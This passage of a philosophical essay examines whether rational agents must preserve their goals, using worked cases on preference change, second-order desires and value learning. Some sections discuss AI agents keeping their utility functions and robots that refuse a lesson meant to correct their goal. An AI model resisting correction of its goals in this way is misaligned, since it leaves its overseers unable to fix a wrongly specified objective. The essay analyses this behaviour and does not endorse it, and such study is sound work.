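A defender of goal preservation can ask how Marian came to give up the goal. If she chose to, she was still aiming at a blue wall when she made a choice that guaranteed she wouldn't get one, so the critics' objection applies to that choice. If the goal simply faded, there was no choice to criticise, but losing interest in a goal doesn't show that it is rational to decide to lose interest. The timing argument therefore works best if an agent can revise a goal without judging the revision by that goal. Agents like the cup robot can't do this, because they choose every modification by its expected utility.

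### Today's score or each day's score

We can write the disagreement as a choice between two quantities, much like the ones that realistic and hedonistic agents maximise. Let o_t be what happens on day t, and let U_t be the function the agent has on that day. The first quantity is

U_1(o_1) + U_1(o_2) + …

and the second is

U_1(o_1) + U_2(o_2) + …

Suppose Marian's utility function gives 10 marks on the second day if the wall is blue, and nothing otherwise. If she loses the goal, she will spend the second day reading, and her new function will give 10 marks for that. The table also counts the times she fails to do what is needed to get whatever she wants at the time.

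| Standard | Press the button | Don't press it |
|---|---|---|
| Marks by the first day's function | 10 | 0 |
| Marks by the function she has each day | 10 | 10 |
| Failures, on the day, to pursue what she then wants | 0 | 0 |

The tie in the second row is a coincidence, and would disappear if Marian's new function assigned higher or lower values. The timing argument relies on the last row, where the tie doesn't depend on how pleased she is with her new life. Its conclusion is only that losing the goal adds no failure, though some critics have read it as a recommendation to maximise the second quantity.

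Marian might also use her present goal to judge the future, but ignore any day on which she won't have that goal. Some ordinary desires work like this. A man who wants lunch tomorrow only because he expects to be hungry has no reason to refuse a medicine that will take away his appetite. Similarly, Marian might want a blue wall only if she will still care about it, and then she has no need to press the button. But if she wants it blue for a friend's visit, whether or not she still cares by then, not pressing the button would defeat her purpose.

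The designer of a machine with a conditional goal would have to choose the zero point carefully. Suppose the machine ignores the days after it loses its goal, so they contribute 0. If a finished wall scores 10 and an unfinished one 0, keeping the goal is worth 10 and losing it is worth 0. If we subtract 10 from both scores, a finished wall scores 0 and an unfinished one −10, and the machine is indifferent between keeping its goal and losing it. If we subtract 1 more, a finished wall scores −1, and the machine would prefer losing its goal to finishing the wall. Subtracting a constant never changes how an ordinary utility function ranks the options, but it does here because the number of days that count depends on what the machine chooses.

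Much of the dispute would disappear if everyone agreed on which sort of goal Marian had. But Southan, Ward and Semler don't limit their argument to goals with a built-in condition. They think having a goal doesn't by itself commit an agent to caring about what happens after it no longer has that goal, while their critics think it usually does.

### Can there be a goal without a desire?

Some critics suspect that Marian doesn't really have a goal on the first day. If an employee tells her boss that finishing a report is her goal, but has no desire to finish it, he might reasonably conclude that she is only being polite. On this view, having a goal means having something inside that steers choices toward it. A system with a working mechanism like this would predict that losing the goal would leave the wall unpainted, so it would press the button.

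The other side defines a terminal goal more broadly, as anything an agent pursues for its own sake. An agent might pursue such a goal without enjoying success, being distressed by failure or feeling attached to the goal. Human goals are rarely like this, but the argument for goal preservation is meant to cover superintelligences that are nothing like us.

The thin definition leaves unclear what pursuing a goal involves. Marian's goal steers her to paint all day, but it has no influence on the choice that most affects whether it is achieved. If this is because the goal covers only what she does while she has it, we are back to the conditional goal. If there is no such condition, the critics can fairly say that her goal isn't guiding her as a goal should. But the point about steering shows only what an agent with a strong goal will do, not that an agent with a weaker one is irrational.

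This difference between prediction and criticism matters for AI safety. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* treats a goal as a utility function and repeats the familiar conclusion that a system fixated on maximising its function will never knowingly alter it. "Never" is too strong, as the hitchhiker's case shows. But we can predict that a machine built to maximise the first of the two quantities will keep its goal because of how it works, whether or not giving it up would be irrational.

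The timing problem causes more trouble for claims about every possible superintelligence. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites it as pushback against instrumental convergence, and quotes Bostrom's version of that thesis, that certain things would increase an agent's chances of realising its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Southan, Ward and Semler accept that this is true of keeping a goal. But the worry about dangerous machines also depends on the claim that agents are likely to *pursue* these things. If means-rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal, that claim needs other support.

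There may be many other reasons to expect agents to preserve their goals. People often protect what they care about, some current AI systems seem to do the same, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful agents that don't. These reasons are stronger for machines that resemble familiar ones than for a mind we know nothing about except that it is intelligent.

### When the later self wants something else

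For Marian, the only question was whether her first goal had any authority on the second day. With people, the later self's desires may also count, because someone whose desires change will live with the new ones, and her life may go well or badly by their standard.

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his friends and family, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would instantly replace these desires with ones that are easy to satisfy, such as desires for mindless work and television, and his lifetime well-being would rise. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* changes the case so that he would read about science all day after taking the pill, and is already very happy without it.

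If only the total satisfaction over his lifetime matters, he should take the pill. The essay argues that if he would rather honour his attachments, taking it could be worse for him, however happy it made him. The political philosopher John Rawls objected that views favouring the pill turn people into "bare persons", ready to abandon their loyalties whenever doing so promises a more satisfying life. Arneson might not mind being a bare person. If he cares more about his own well-being than about Sam and the rest, taking the pill already fits his present desires.

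Future desires seem to count as well as present ones. A thirty-year-old who doesn't care what happens to her in old age may spend everything she earns, but she will care when she is seventy. Most of us think she is being imprudent, and her present desires alone can't explain why.

The essay's explanation is that the pensioner's desires will exist whatever the young woman does, so if she ignores them, she ignores something real. The desires that the pill would give Arneson exist only if he takes it, so if he refuses, nobody is left disappointed. The essay connects this with what it calls *preference-affecting* views, citing the philosophers Barry, Bykvist and Dietz. On these views, it is good to satisfy preferences but neutral to create new ones and satisfy them. One version counts only the preferences that exist now, and another counts only those that will exist whatever we choose.

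### Giving each self a share of the vote

A different response is to score each option by the present function and the later one, and take a weighted average. If w is the weight on the later function, an option's score is

(1 − w) × (present marks) + w × (later marks)

Suppose Nora, who is thirty, must decide whether to save for her old age and whether to leave the mountains, which she loves, for a job in the city. She expects that after a few years in the city she would love it and stop caring about mountains. If she stays, her tastes will remain the same. Suppose also, for now, that all her marks are on the same scale.

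| Option | Present function | Later function | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend now | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Save | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Stay in the mountains | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Move to the city | 4 | 18 | 11 |

Under her present utility function, Nora should spend her money and stay where she is. Under the equal weighting, she should save and move. If we count only the preferences she will have whatever she does, she should save and stay, because she will have her old-age preferences either way but will love the city only if she moves. This agrees with what most people would say about pensions and what many would say about Arneson's pill.

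The weighted method depends on several numbers that are hard to justify. Moving wins only if w is above 3/7, or about 0.43, and Nora can't use the method to decide whether her later self deserves that much weight. She could also give her past self a share. Suppose that as a girl she dreamed of living in the mountains and would have given staying 10 marks and moving 0. If past, present and future get weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, staying scores 10 and moving scores 0 + 1.6 + 7.2 = 8.8, so staying wins. Few adults feel bound by a childhood wish to drive trains, but someone who has spent twenty years working toward a goal may feel that those years should count.

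Nora also has to predict her own tastes, which may be difficult if she has never lived in a city. If the move doesn't change her, city life will go on scoring 4 by the function she already has. With equal weights, and a probability p that the move does change her, moving has an expected score of

11p + 4(1 − p)

which is more than 10 only if p is above 6/7. She would have to be about 86% sure that the city would change her.

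Combining Nora's two functions also raises the problem of comparing Alice's 10 with Bob's. If we halve all the marks from Nora's later function, moving will score 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 6.5, which is lower than the score for staying. Equal weighting therefore means little until the two functions share a scale.

If the common scale has no upper limit, the later self can outweigh the present one even when its weight is small. With w at 0.1, moving scores higher overall once it gets more than 64 marks on the later function. A drug that made a person thrilled by everything could exceed that. The essay on Arneson's pill considers a similar compromise, in which giving up your attachments can be better for you only if the gain in well-being passes some threshold. It rejects the compromise because a large enough gain would still override what the person cares about.

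We might instead deny that lives with very different desires are comparable. Arneson suggests that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should be "neither glad nor sad" for the friend's sake. This view avoids having to choose a scale, but it also seems to leave us with no reason, as far as the friend's own good is concerned, to stop someone from slipping the pill into the friend's coffee.

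Counting only the preferences that will exist whatever the agent chooses also has a drawback. Suppose Nora must become either a lawyer or a doctor, and either career will change what she wants. She currently likes both equally, but she would come to love her life as a doctor and hate it as a lawyer. Each set of later preferences would exist only if she chose that career, so neither counts, and this standard gives her no reason to prefer medicine.

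An *asymmetric* view avoids that advice. When a choice creates new preferences, this view counts their frustration against the choice but gives no credit for their satisfaction. Nora should then avoid the law, because she would become someone with good reason to complain, but she still has no reason to move to the city just to become someone who loves it there. The timing argument also counts failures and gives no credit for new successes. Unlike that argument, the asymmetric view still counts Nora's present wish to live in the mountains against the move, even though she would lose that wish once she settled in the city.

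## Can preferences about preferences overrule the preferences they judge?

Nora's two sets of preferences belonged to different times in her life, but preferences can also clash at a single moment, when one is about another. Suppose Ruth smokes and prefers smoking to abstaining whenever she has the choice, but would prefer not to have this preference. Her second preference is a *meta-preference*, a preference about which preferences to have or how much weight they should get.

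The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions other people in Ruth's position, such as a daydreamer who would prefer not to prefer things that can't happen. Some philosophers use these cases to argue that we can criticise even preferences that don't rest on any others. On their view, Ruth's preference for smoking can be criticised because it conflicts with her second-order preference. If they are right, an agent can judge its goals by a standard of its own that differs from those goals.

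### Wanting one desire to win

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the best-known account of preferences about preferences. It distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have some first-order desire. Frankfurt uses the word "will" for the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act.

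Someone with a second-order desire may want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he may even make sure he can't. If Ruth instead wants her desire to abstain to be the one that moves her to act, she has what Frankfurt calls a *second-order volition*.

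The doctor is also a problem for a simple definition of valuing something as desiring to desire it. He desires to desire the drug but sees nothing good in taking it. We could repair the definition by counting a desire only if the person wants to have it for its own sake. This would exclude the doctor's craving, which he wants for the sake of his patients.

Frankfurt compares two addicts to show what second-order volitions add. Both want to take the drug, both also want to refrain, and both always give in. The unwilling addict wants his desire to refrain to determine what he does. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, has no second-order volitions. He may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him. When they give in, only the unwilling addict can say that something other than himself made him do it, because he had sided with his desire to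 refrain, while the wanton had sided with neither desire.

Frankfurt allows that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, and that these volitions needn't have anything to do with morality. So if they have authority over other desires, it can't come from how carefully they were formed.

### Why should the higher desire count for more?

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asks why we couldn't be wantons about our second-order volitions too. These volitions are themselves desires, so adding one to a conflict "is just to increase the number of contenders". Suppose Ruth has a desire to smoke, a desire to abstain, and a desire that her desire to abstain should win. If she doesn't care whether the third desire is satisfied, it is just one more desire in the conflict. If she does care, we can describe her concern as a fourth desire and ask whether she cares if that one is satisfied.

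Frankfurt saw that the series of higher-order desires could go on forever. He replied that a person can end it non-arbitrarily by identifying decisively with one of her first-order desires. Her commitment then "resounds" through all the higher levels. For example, someone who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work can insist that there is no further question whether he wants to want this.

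Watson thinks the reply is either weak or damaging to Frankfurt's theory. If a decisive commitment is only a refusal to go up another level, the stopping point is still arbitrary. If the commitment itself gives a desire its special status, the levels no longer matter, because a person can commit herself directly to a course of action. Ruth, for example, can commit herself to not smoking without first forming a view about her desires.

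Frankfurt later came to see identification as a kind of decision. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe his comparison with someone who checks a sum repeatedly. At some point she decides that she has checked enough and settles on an answer. She needn't believe that further checks would never turn up a conflict.

This makes it easier to see how stopping could be reasonable, but repeated checks may tell us less about desires than about sums. Getting the same total three times is evidence that the total is correct, because mistakes would usually produce different totals. If Ruth asks herself three times whether she wants to be rid of her taste for smoking and answers yes each time, she learns that her attitude is steady. Her attitude can be correct only if there is something for it to be correct about.

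The philosopher Scanlon observes that over about twenty-five years, Frankfurt's emphasis shifted from whether a person's first-order desires agree with her higher-order volitions to whether she identifies wholeheartedly with some of these attitudes. If being wholehearted means that nothing in her pulls against the commitment, it doesn't require a further desire, so it avoids the regress. But a person can be wholehearted about a mistake, and wholeheartedness can't guide Ruth while she is torn, because she has no wholehearted attitude to consult.

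Watson himself gives the authority to values instead. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would say define a good and defensible life, if she were calm and not deceiving herself. Together with her beliefs, they produce her judgements about what to do. She acts unfreely when something else, such as hunger, anger or a craving, moves her to act against those judgements.

On this account, Ruth first asks whether smoking is worth doing. Suppose she decides that it isn't, because it is damaging her lungs. The damage also gives her a reason to want her desire to abstain to guide what she does. This second-order volition follows from her judgement about smoking, and if she learned that cigarettes were harmless, she would lose her reason for both the judgement and the volition. The meta-preference gets its weight from reasons she could have stated without mentioning her desires.

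A meta-preference can also lack such support. Watson describes someone who feels a strong aversion to divorce because of his upbringing, though he no longer sees any reason to stay married. Ruth's wish to lose her taste for smoking might likewise be left over from a household where smoking was shameful. In that case, being second-order wouldn't make the wish any better than the taste it opposes.

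Other work casts doubt on the idea that a person's higher-order desires show who she really is. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) argues that an alcoholic can sincerely want her desire to drink to have no effect, even though that desire remains a central part of her. The Experimental Philosophy Blog reports that people tend to place a rejected desire outside the agent's true self if it is a desire to do something bad, but inside if it is a desire to do something good. If a desire's level alone determined whether it belonged to the true self, people should have treated the two cases alike. However, these findings are about how people classify desires, and people could be classifying them wrongly.

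A conflict between levels also doesn't determine which one should change. Ruth could get rid of her taste for smoking, or drop her objection to it and become a contented smoker. *It's Easy Being Free* points out that the second option is open in principle and may sometimes be more rational. It adds that people revise their conceptions of themselves quite readily when they face this sort of conflict.

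### One function leaves no second judge

Decision theory offers a way to put both of Ruth's attitudes into one ranking. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave preferences about preferences a formal treatment in *Preference among Preferences* (1974). In his theory, preferences rank propositions, and a proposition's utility is the expected utility of its being true. "Ruth prefers smoking to abstaining" is itself a proposition, so Ruth can rank it like any other. If S is smoking, N is not smoking, and > means "is preferred to", her two attitudes are

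S > N

(N > S) > (S > N)

These don't contradict each other. The first line compares two things she might do, and the second compares two ways she might be.

The economist Amartya Sen also wrote about second-order preferences, in 1977. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he emphasised in the same work that people's preferences reflect concern for others and commitments to traditions and moral ideas as well as their own welfare. A person with several such concerns could rank whole orderings of her options. For example, Ruth might have one ordering based on her own comfort and another based on her children's good, and prefer to live by the second.

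Now suppose Ruth has a single utility function that includes everything she cares about. It gives 5 marks for the pleasure of smoking, which she gets only if she has a taste for it, and 3 marks for the health benefits of abstaining. It also gives 4 marks for losing the taste, which would satisfy her meta-preference.

| Outcome | Pleasure | Health | Meta-preference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the taste and smokes | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
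| Has the taste and abstains | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Loses the taste and smokes | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Loses the taste and abstains | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

While Ruth has the taste, she prefers smoking to abstaining by 5 to 3, and her meta-preference adds nothing to either option. If she lost the taste, it would add 4 to both. In each case it adds the same amount to both options, so it cannot affect which one she prefers.

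The meta-preference can make a difference only when an action affects the taste itself. If a clinic offers to remove the taste, Ruth's total will rise from 5 marks to 7, so she will accept any treatment whose burden is less than 2 marks. But if the meta-preference were worth 1 mark instead of 4, her total without the taste, in the last row, would be 4, and she would refuse even a treatment with no burden. She would still count losing the taste in the treatment's favour, but the pleasure of smoking would outweigh it.

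The meta-preference can also affect what she does today. Suppose that abstaining now has a 60% chance of removing the taste by tomorrow, and that she values this just as much as losing it today. Abstaining then has an expected utility of 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.4, against 5 for smoking, so she abstains. She prefers abstaining overall once she includes this effect, so her meta-preference has not overruled a preference for smoking. Her desire for the pleasure of smoking was outweighed, as it also would have been if the price of cigarettes had gone up enough.

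If an agent has one complete utility function, a meta-preference is only another term in it. The agent can't use the meta-preference to overrule the function's total, because the total already includes it. Some people reserve "utility function" for preferences about the outside world and treat meta-preferences separately. The agent still needs a rule for combining the two, and if that rule ranks every option consistently, a single function can still describe the result.

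The table also shows that a rational agent wants to lose a preference only if it cares about the preference for some reason beyond how it makes the agent act. Without the meta-preference column, keeping the taste would score 5 and losing it 3, so Ruth would keep it, much as the cup robot keeps its function. To want to lose it, she needs a further reason, such as hating being dependent on cigarettes.

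Many unwilling smokers don't seem to be like this. They object to smoking, and to their taste for it only because it makes them smoke. If such a smoker thinks abstaining is better overall but smokes anyway, one ranking can't represent both what she thinks best and what she does. Watson's account describes her more accurately because it allows her motives to conflict with her values. The collapse argument is therefore about agents whose choices follow a single ranking, and people's choices often don't.

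A complete utility function also does not show that Ruth's meta-preference is good, since a smoker who was proud of her craving could be just as consistent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable.

### When there is something left to settle

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also criticise utility functions for assuming complete preferences. They list alternatives that allow gaps, such as utilities that are ranges instead of single numbers. If an agent's ranking has gaps, a meta-preference may help it choose between options it hasn't ranked against each other.

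Suppose Ruth doesn't know how to compare pleasure with health. Let h be the weight she gives health, and 1 − h the weight she gives pleasure. Leaving out her wish to lose the taste, smoking scores 5 × (1 − h) and abstaining scores 3h, so abstaining scores higher if h is above 0.625. If every weight from 0.5 to 0.8 seems acceptable to her, her preferences don't rank the two options. She might also have a meta-preference that health should get a weight of at least 0.7 whenever it conflicts with pleasure. This ranks abstaining above smoking without overruling her other preferences, since they left the two options unranked.

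How much authority this gives the meta-preference depends on why the ranking had a gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that we can fill in exactly one way, gaps that we can fill in several ways, and gaps that we can't fill. If Ruth already has a definite weight that she would discover by thinking harder, her rule could be wrong about it. If that weight were 0.55, for instance, the rule would make her abstain when she really prefers to smoke. But if several weights are open to her, the rule may help to create her preference. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that "Reasons do not come with previously assigned weights" and that people assign them as they decide. If no weight makes sense, she can still follow her rule, but it doesn't show that health is worth more to her than pleasure.

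Circular preferences create a different kind of problem. The same encyclopedia describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with A again and has lost 30 cents.

Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A may well prefer not to have circular preferences. But that meta-preference doesn't determine which of the three she should change, since reversing any one of them would break the circle. Reversing the last gives the order A, B, C, while reversing the first gives B, C, A. To choose, she needs a more specific meta-preference, such as a preference for keeping the comparisons she feels surest about.

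Meta-preferences can also conflict with one another. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, describes Sharon, whose addiction to marijuana makes her want to go on wanting it, although she also wants to stop wanting it. The second of these desires prevails when she decides to enter a rehabilitation programme. If neither had prevailed, she would have had no settled second-order volition to resolve the conflict between her first-order desires. Frankfurt thought a severe conflict of this kind could paralyse a person or leave her a bystander to whatever moved her.

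### Building one utility function from many preferences

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has sketched a procedure for turning a person's incomplete and contradictory preferences into one utility function. He wants a utility function because it would be more stable than those preferences and easier to apply in new situations. The procedure gives meta-preferences a special role.

Armstrong starts with the judgements a person makes in her own mental models of the world. Any judgement that one outcome is better than another, that an action was a mistake, or that someone is dangerous counts as a preference. Judgements she would have made in a slightly different situation can also count, such as wanting sushi if she had walked past the restaurant. He excludes judgements from unreasonable situations, because drugs, brain surgery or the right manipulation could get people to endorse almost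 anything.

The basic method is to weight each preference by its intensity and add the results. If u_1, u_2 and so on are the utility functions for the separate preferences, and w_1, w_2 and so on are their weights, the total is

U = w_1 · u_1 + w_2 · u_2 + …

A meta-preference can raise or lower the weights of other preferences. Suppose Ruth's preferences for pleasure and health each have a weight of 1, and smoking scores 5 while abstaining scores 3. Her meta-preference that the pleasure of smoking should count for less halves the weight on pleasure. Smoking now scores 2.5 and abstaining still scores 3, so abstaining wins, as it would with any weight on pleasure below 0.6.

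In the table, the meta-preference added the same number to smoking and abstaining, so it could never reverse their order while Ruth's taste stayed the same. Here it multiplies one of the terms, which changes the gap between smoking and abstaining. A meta-preference can therefore overrule another preference in this procedure, but only because the procedure's designer decided that it could. The designer now has to answer Watson's question about why a second-order desire should count for more.

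Addition isn't always the right way to combine preferences. Someone who wants to be both honest and kind may not accept complete dishonesty in exchange for a great deal of kindness. For preferences about what kind of person to be, Armstrong suggests a *smooth minimum*, a combined score that stays close to the lowest individual score. The robots' joint function, which counted only the smaller of the number of cups and the number of plates, worked similarly. A person's meta-preferences could help determine which method to use for which of her preferences.

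Strong meta-preferences can change the procedure itself, while weak ones only adjust its results. Armstrong admits that the line between strong and weak is somewhat arbitrary, as is his choice of starting method. He compares the method to a rough design for a racing car, with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, that a later designer may change almost completely. He wants an adequate result and doubts that an optimal one exists.

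One objection is that many people have terrible meta-preferences. Someone might confidently want to feel no sympathy for outsiders, although he is moved whenever he meets one who needs help. A procedure that let his meta-preference override his sympathy would make him worse. Armstrong replies that he would give ordinary preferences more weight than meta-preferences in such cases. That seems sensible, but then the designer, rather than the person who holds the preferences, judges which meta-preferences are terrible.

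### A preference for ignoring such preferences

Suppose one of Ruth's meta-preferences is "give no weight to preferences about preferences". This is a preference about preferences, so it applies to itself. If the procedure follows it, the procedure must give it no weight. But then nothing prevents the procedure from counting meta-preferences as usual, including this one.

Let x be the weight of Ruth's meta-preferences, and suppose it is 1 unless some preference lowers it. If x must be either 0 or 1, it has no consistent value, like the self-referring utility with the same restriction. If x can be a fraction, and this meta-preference lowers it in proportion to its own weight, then x = 1 − x, so x is 0.5. Ruth's meta-preferences would then get half their usual weight, even though she didn't ask for half.

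A designer could avoid the circle by applying each meta-preference once and then stopping, but the result would depend on the order. Suppose Ruth has both this meta-preference and the one that halves the weight of smoking. If the procedure starts with this one, it discards the other, and smoking wins by 5 to 3. If it starts with the halving and leaves the halved weight in place, abstaining wins by 3 to 2.5. Ruth's preferences don't determine which should come first.

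She could revise her meta-preference to "give no weight to any *other* preference about preferences", so that it doesn't apply to itself. This is consistent, but she now needs a reason to exempt this one, and the reason can't be that it is a preference about preferences.

The designer could also decide from the start to ignore all meta-preferences. Then x is 0 and stays there. Ruth gets what she asked for, but not because she asked, so the contradiction disappears. Ignoring meta-preferences is therefore a coherent policy, as long as its justification isn't itself a meta-preference.

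The opposite demand, "always give full weight to preferences about preferences", is itself a preference about preferences, so it has weight only if the procedure already counts them. In that case, it supports the policy already in place. A policy of ignoring such preferences is also consistent, so the demand's support for itself gives the designer no reason to count them rather than ignore them.

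### Choosing what to want

When people try to change their preferences, they must choose the new ones using the outlook they already have. Suppose Ruth can live by a carefree, moderate or strict outlook. Under each outlook, she would rate the three possible lives differently.

| Outlook doing the scoring | Carefree life | Moderate life | Strict life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carefree | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Moderate | 3 | 6 | 7 |
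| Strict | 0 | 4 | 9 |

Ruth starts out carefree. If she looks only one step ahead, she becomes moderate, because her carefree outlook scores a moderate life 6 and a carefree one 5. Her moderate outlook scores a strict life 7 and a moderate one 6, so she then becomes strict and stays that way. She approves of each change at the time, but ends up with the life her original outlook ranked last. If she had foreseen the second change, she would have compared 5 for staying carefree with 2 for ending up strict, and stayed carefree unless she could make sure she stopped at moderate.

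A woman who was strict from the beginning would have stayed strict and rated that life 9. Both women end up with the same outlook and approve of it, although one of them would once have refused it. We can't tell from their present approval which woman took which path.

A preference that someone has chosen may not work like an ordinary one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Elijah Millgram. A car salesman makes himself like the useless accessories his company sells, because this will help him sell them. When he loses his job, the dealer offers him a car with all of them. He remembers why he came to like them and doesn't act on the preference. Millgram concludes that it was never a genuine desire, because it lacked the commitments that normally come with one. The salesman would have needed to acquire those commitments or forget how he came by the preference.

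His conclusion may be too strong, since people who take up running only to lose weight often keep running after they have lost it. But by then they have usually found something else to like about running. The salesman had not, so when his reason for having the preference disappeared, he had no reason left to act on it.

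## Can an agent be uncertain about its own utility function?

Ruth's wants conflicted, but she could have listed them. An agent might instead be unsure which utility function it ought to have, and treat this as a question that evidence can answer. Designers have reason to want such an agent because they are unlikely to specify a complicated goal correctly on the first attempt, and an agent with doubts might accept a correction that a realistic agent would resist.

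### Several functions under one fixed rule

A robot that wonders which utility function it has can look at its own code. But it can wonder whether cups are the right thing to value only if something else in its design determines what would make them right.

Arbital's *Preference framework* defines a preference framework as a fixed algorithm that determines what an agent prefers among final outcomes, and whose answer may change with evidence or circumstances. The term is broader than "utility function", and it doesn't presume that the agent's preferences fit a single coherent function. In *Meta-utility function*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defines a meta-utility function as a preference framework built from several simple utility functions. An agent with such a framework might pursue different functions depending on whether someone has pressed a switch, or it might learn from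 data which function is correct.

An agent that learns its utility function in this way is a *value learner*. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, cites Dewey's 2011 suggestion that an agent could use machine learning to learn moral facts as well as facts about the world. We can write the rule for such an agent as a sum over the candidate functions U_1, U_2 and so on:

U*(h) = P(U_1 | h) · U_1(h) + P(U_2 | h) · U_2(h) + …

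Here h is the whole history of what the agent does and perceives, and P(U_1 | h) is the probability that U_1 is the right function, given the evidence in h. The agent chooses the actions with the highest expected U*. The probabilities change as evidence comes in, but the rule stays the same.

### A free lesson

Suppose a robot can make 100 cups or 100 plates. The evidence so far gives a probability of 0.6 that cups are the right thing to make and 0.4 that plates are. A free lesson would reveal which is right. Whether the robot takes the lesson depends on how its designers built the uncertainty into it.

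A *plain* robot values cups for now, but its code will replace the cup function with the plate function if the lesson favours plates. Because it scores the future by its present function, it expects 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60 from the lesson and 100 from refusing, so it refuses.

A *learning* robot has the meta-utility function, which gives one mark per cup if cups are right and one mark per plate if plates are right. The robot takes the lesson because it will then make 100 of the right thing in either case, for an expected score of 100 marks. Committing to cups now has an expected score of 0.6 × 100 = 60.

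Giving the robot a mixture of the two functions isn't enough. Suppose an *averaging* robot gives 0.6 marks per cup and 0.4 marks per plate, and its code will adjust these weights after the lesson. By its present weights, 100 cups are worth 60 marks and 100 plates are worth 40. The lesson would lead the robot to make cups with probability 0.6 and plates with probability 0.4, so it is worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 marks. Making cups without the lesson is worth 60, so this robot refuses the lesson too.

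| Option | Plain robot | Averaging robot | Learning robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lesson | 60 | 52 | 100 |
| Refuse it and make cups | 100 | 60 | 60 |

The averaging robot goes wrong because it gives each plate only 0.4 marks even in the case where the lesson has shown that plates are right. The learning robot gives each plate full marks in that case, even when it is still planning. This difference matches the two ways Armstrong describes to model an agent that updates its values. The agent can have a probability distribution over values that changes with new information, or we can treat it as a series of agents, each of which uses the information to determine its successor's values.

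The learning robot's choice is an instance of a general result about free information. If p_1 and p_2 are the probabilities of the two candidates, then

p_1 · max U_1 + p_2 · max U_2 ≥ max (p_1 · U_1 + p_2 · U_2)

On the left, the robot chooses the best action after it learns which function is right, while on the right it has to choose one action for both cases. The robot that learns first can still take the action it would have taken otherwise, so the information can't lower its expected score unless the process of getting it does.

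When the learning robot switches from cups to plates, only its beliefs change, as with the AI whose aim depended on a mathematical conjecture. The robot still judges everything by the same rule, much as a single complete utility function included Ruth's meta-preference. The rule is reflectively stable under this kind of learning, because a robot that scores its future by the rule has no reason to remove its learning code.

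### Is wanting something the same as believing it good?

The learning robot wants to make cups more strongly as it becomes more confident that cups are right. A more general thesis, which the philosopher David Lewis called Desire as Belief, is that all rational agents desire something exactly as much as they believe it to be good. Lewis argued in 1988 and again in 1996 that this thesis conflicts with decision theory. He was criticising philosophers who reject the view, held by followers of David Hume, that beliefs alone don't settle what anybody should want.

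In a simple version of the argument, Omar thinks it 50% likely that his sister will move to Lisbon and 60% likely that the move would be good, and he treats the two questions as unrelated. According to the thesis, his desire that she move has a strength of 0.6. A friend then tells him that she is moving, or that the move would be good, or both. This excludes the 20% chance that neither is true, so Omar's belief that the move would be good rises to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. According to the thesis, his desire should rise to 0.75 as well.

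Now suppose Omar learns that his sister is moving. That alone makes the friend's hint true, so the hint is no longer evidence that the move is good, and his belief that it is good returns to 0.6. His desire for the move should fall too, although he has learned only that he is getting what he wanted.

This contradicts decision theory only if becoming certain of something leaves its desirability unchanged. *Desire Expectation Invariance* calls this assumption Invariance and argues that it is false. One reason to doubt it is that if desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, something Omar already knows is no longer news. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, likewise argues that the proof depends on an assumption that Lewis's own principles refute.

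According to Byrne and Hájek (1997) in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Lewis also relied on the assumption that an agent may rationally respond to evidence by Jeffrey conditionalising. This means changing the probabilities of some claims and adjusting the rest in proportion, as Omar does in both of his updates. Without an assumption like this, we couldn't require the thesis to hold both before and after he hears the news.

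The main reply replaces belief with expectation. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) argues that followers and opponents of Hume should both accept that a rational person desires things as much as their expected goodness, which is consistent with decision theory. The expected goodness of the move, calculated on the supposition that Omar's sister moves, is 0.6 before the hint, after the hint, and after he learns that she is going, so his desire never has to change. A value learner needs only this weaker principle, because it scores an action by averaging how good the results would be.

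Other replies try to keep the link between desire and belief. Byrne and Hájek suggest that an opponent of Hume could adopt causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would bring about rather than by what it would be evidence for. The opponent could also say that the refutation applies only to extremely idealised agents, or that decision theory can't express the view at all. Williams (2010) answers in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that versions of Lewis's argument still work against causal decision theory on certain assumptions about how we formulate it, and argues that the one formulation that blocks them is objectionable for other reasons. Hájek and Pettit (2004) explore in *Desire Beyond Belief* the possibility that how good something is depends partly on the agent's own state of mind. Omar's two beliefs about the move might then concern different things, because his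 state of mind changed in between.

### Who chooses the candidates and the scale?

The learning robot can use evidence to estimate how likely each candidate is, but somebody must first decide which functions are candidates. Suppose the designers wanted bowls but left them off the list, so that bowls start with a probability of 0. Conditioning on evidence multiplies this probability by other numbers, so it remains 0. If the owner seems unhappy about cups, the robot will conclude that plates are right. If the owner then seems unhappy about plates, the robot will have to find some explanation that involves only cups and plates.

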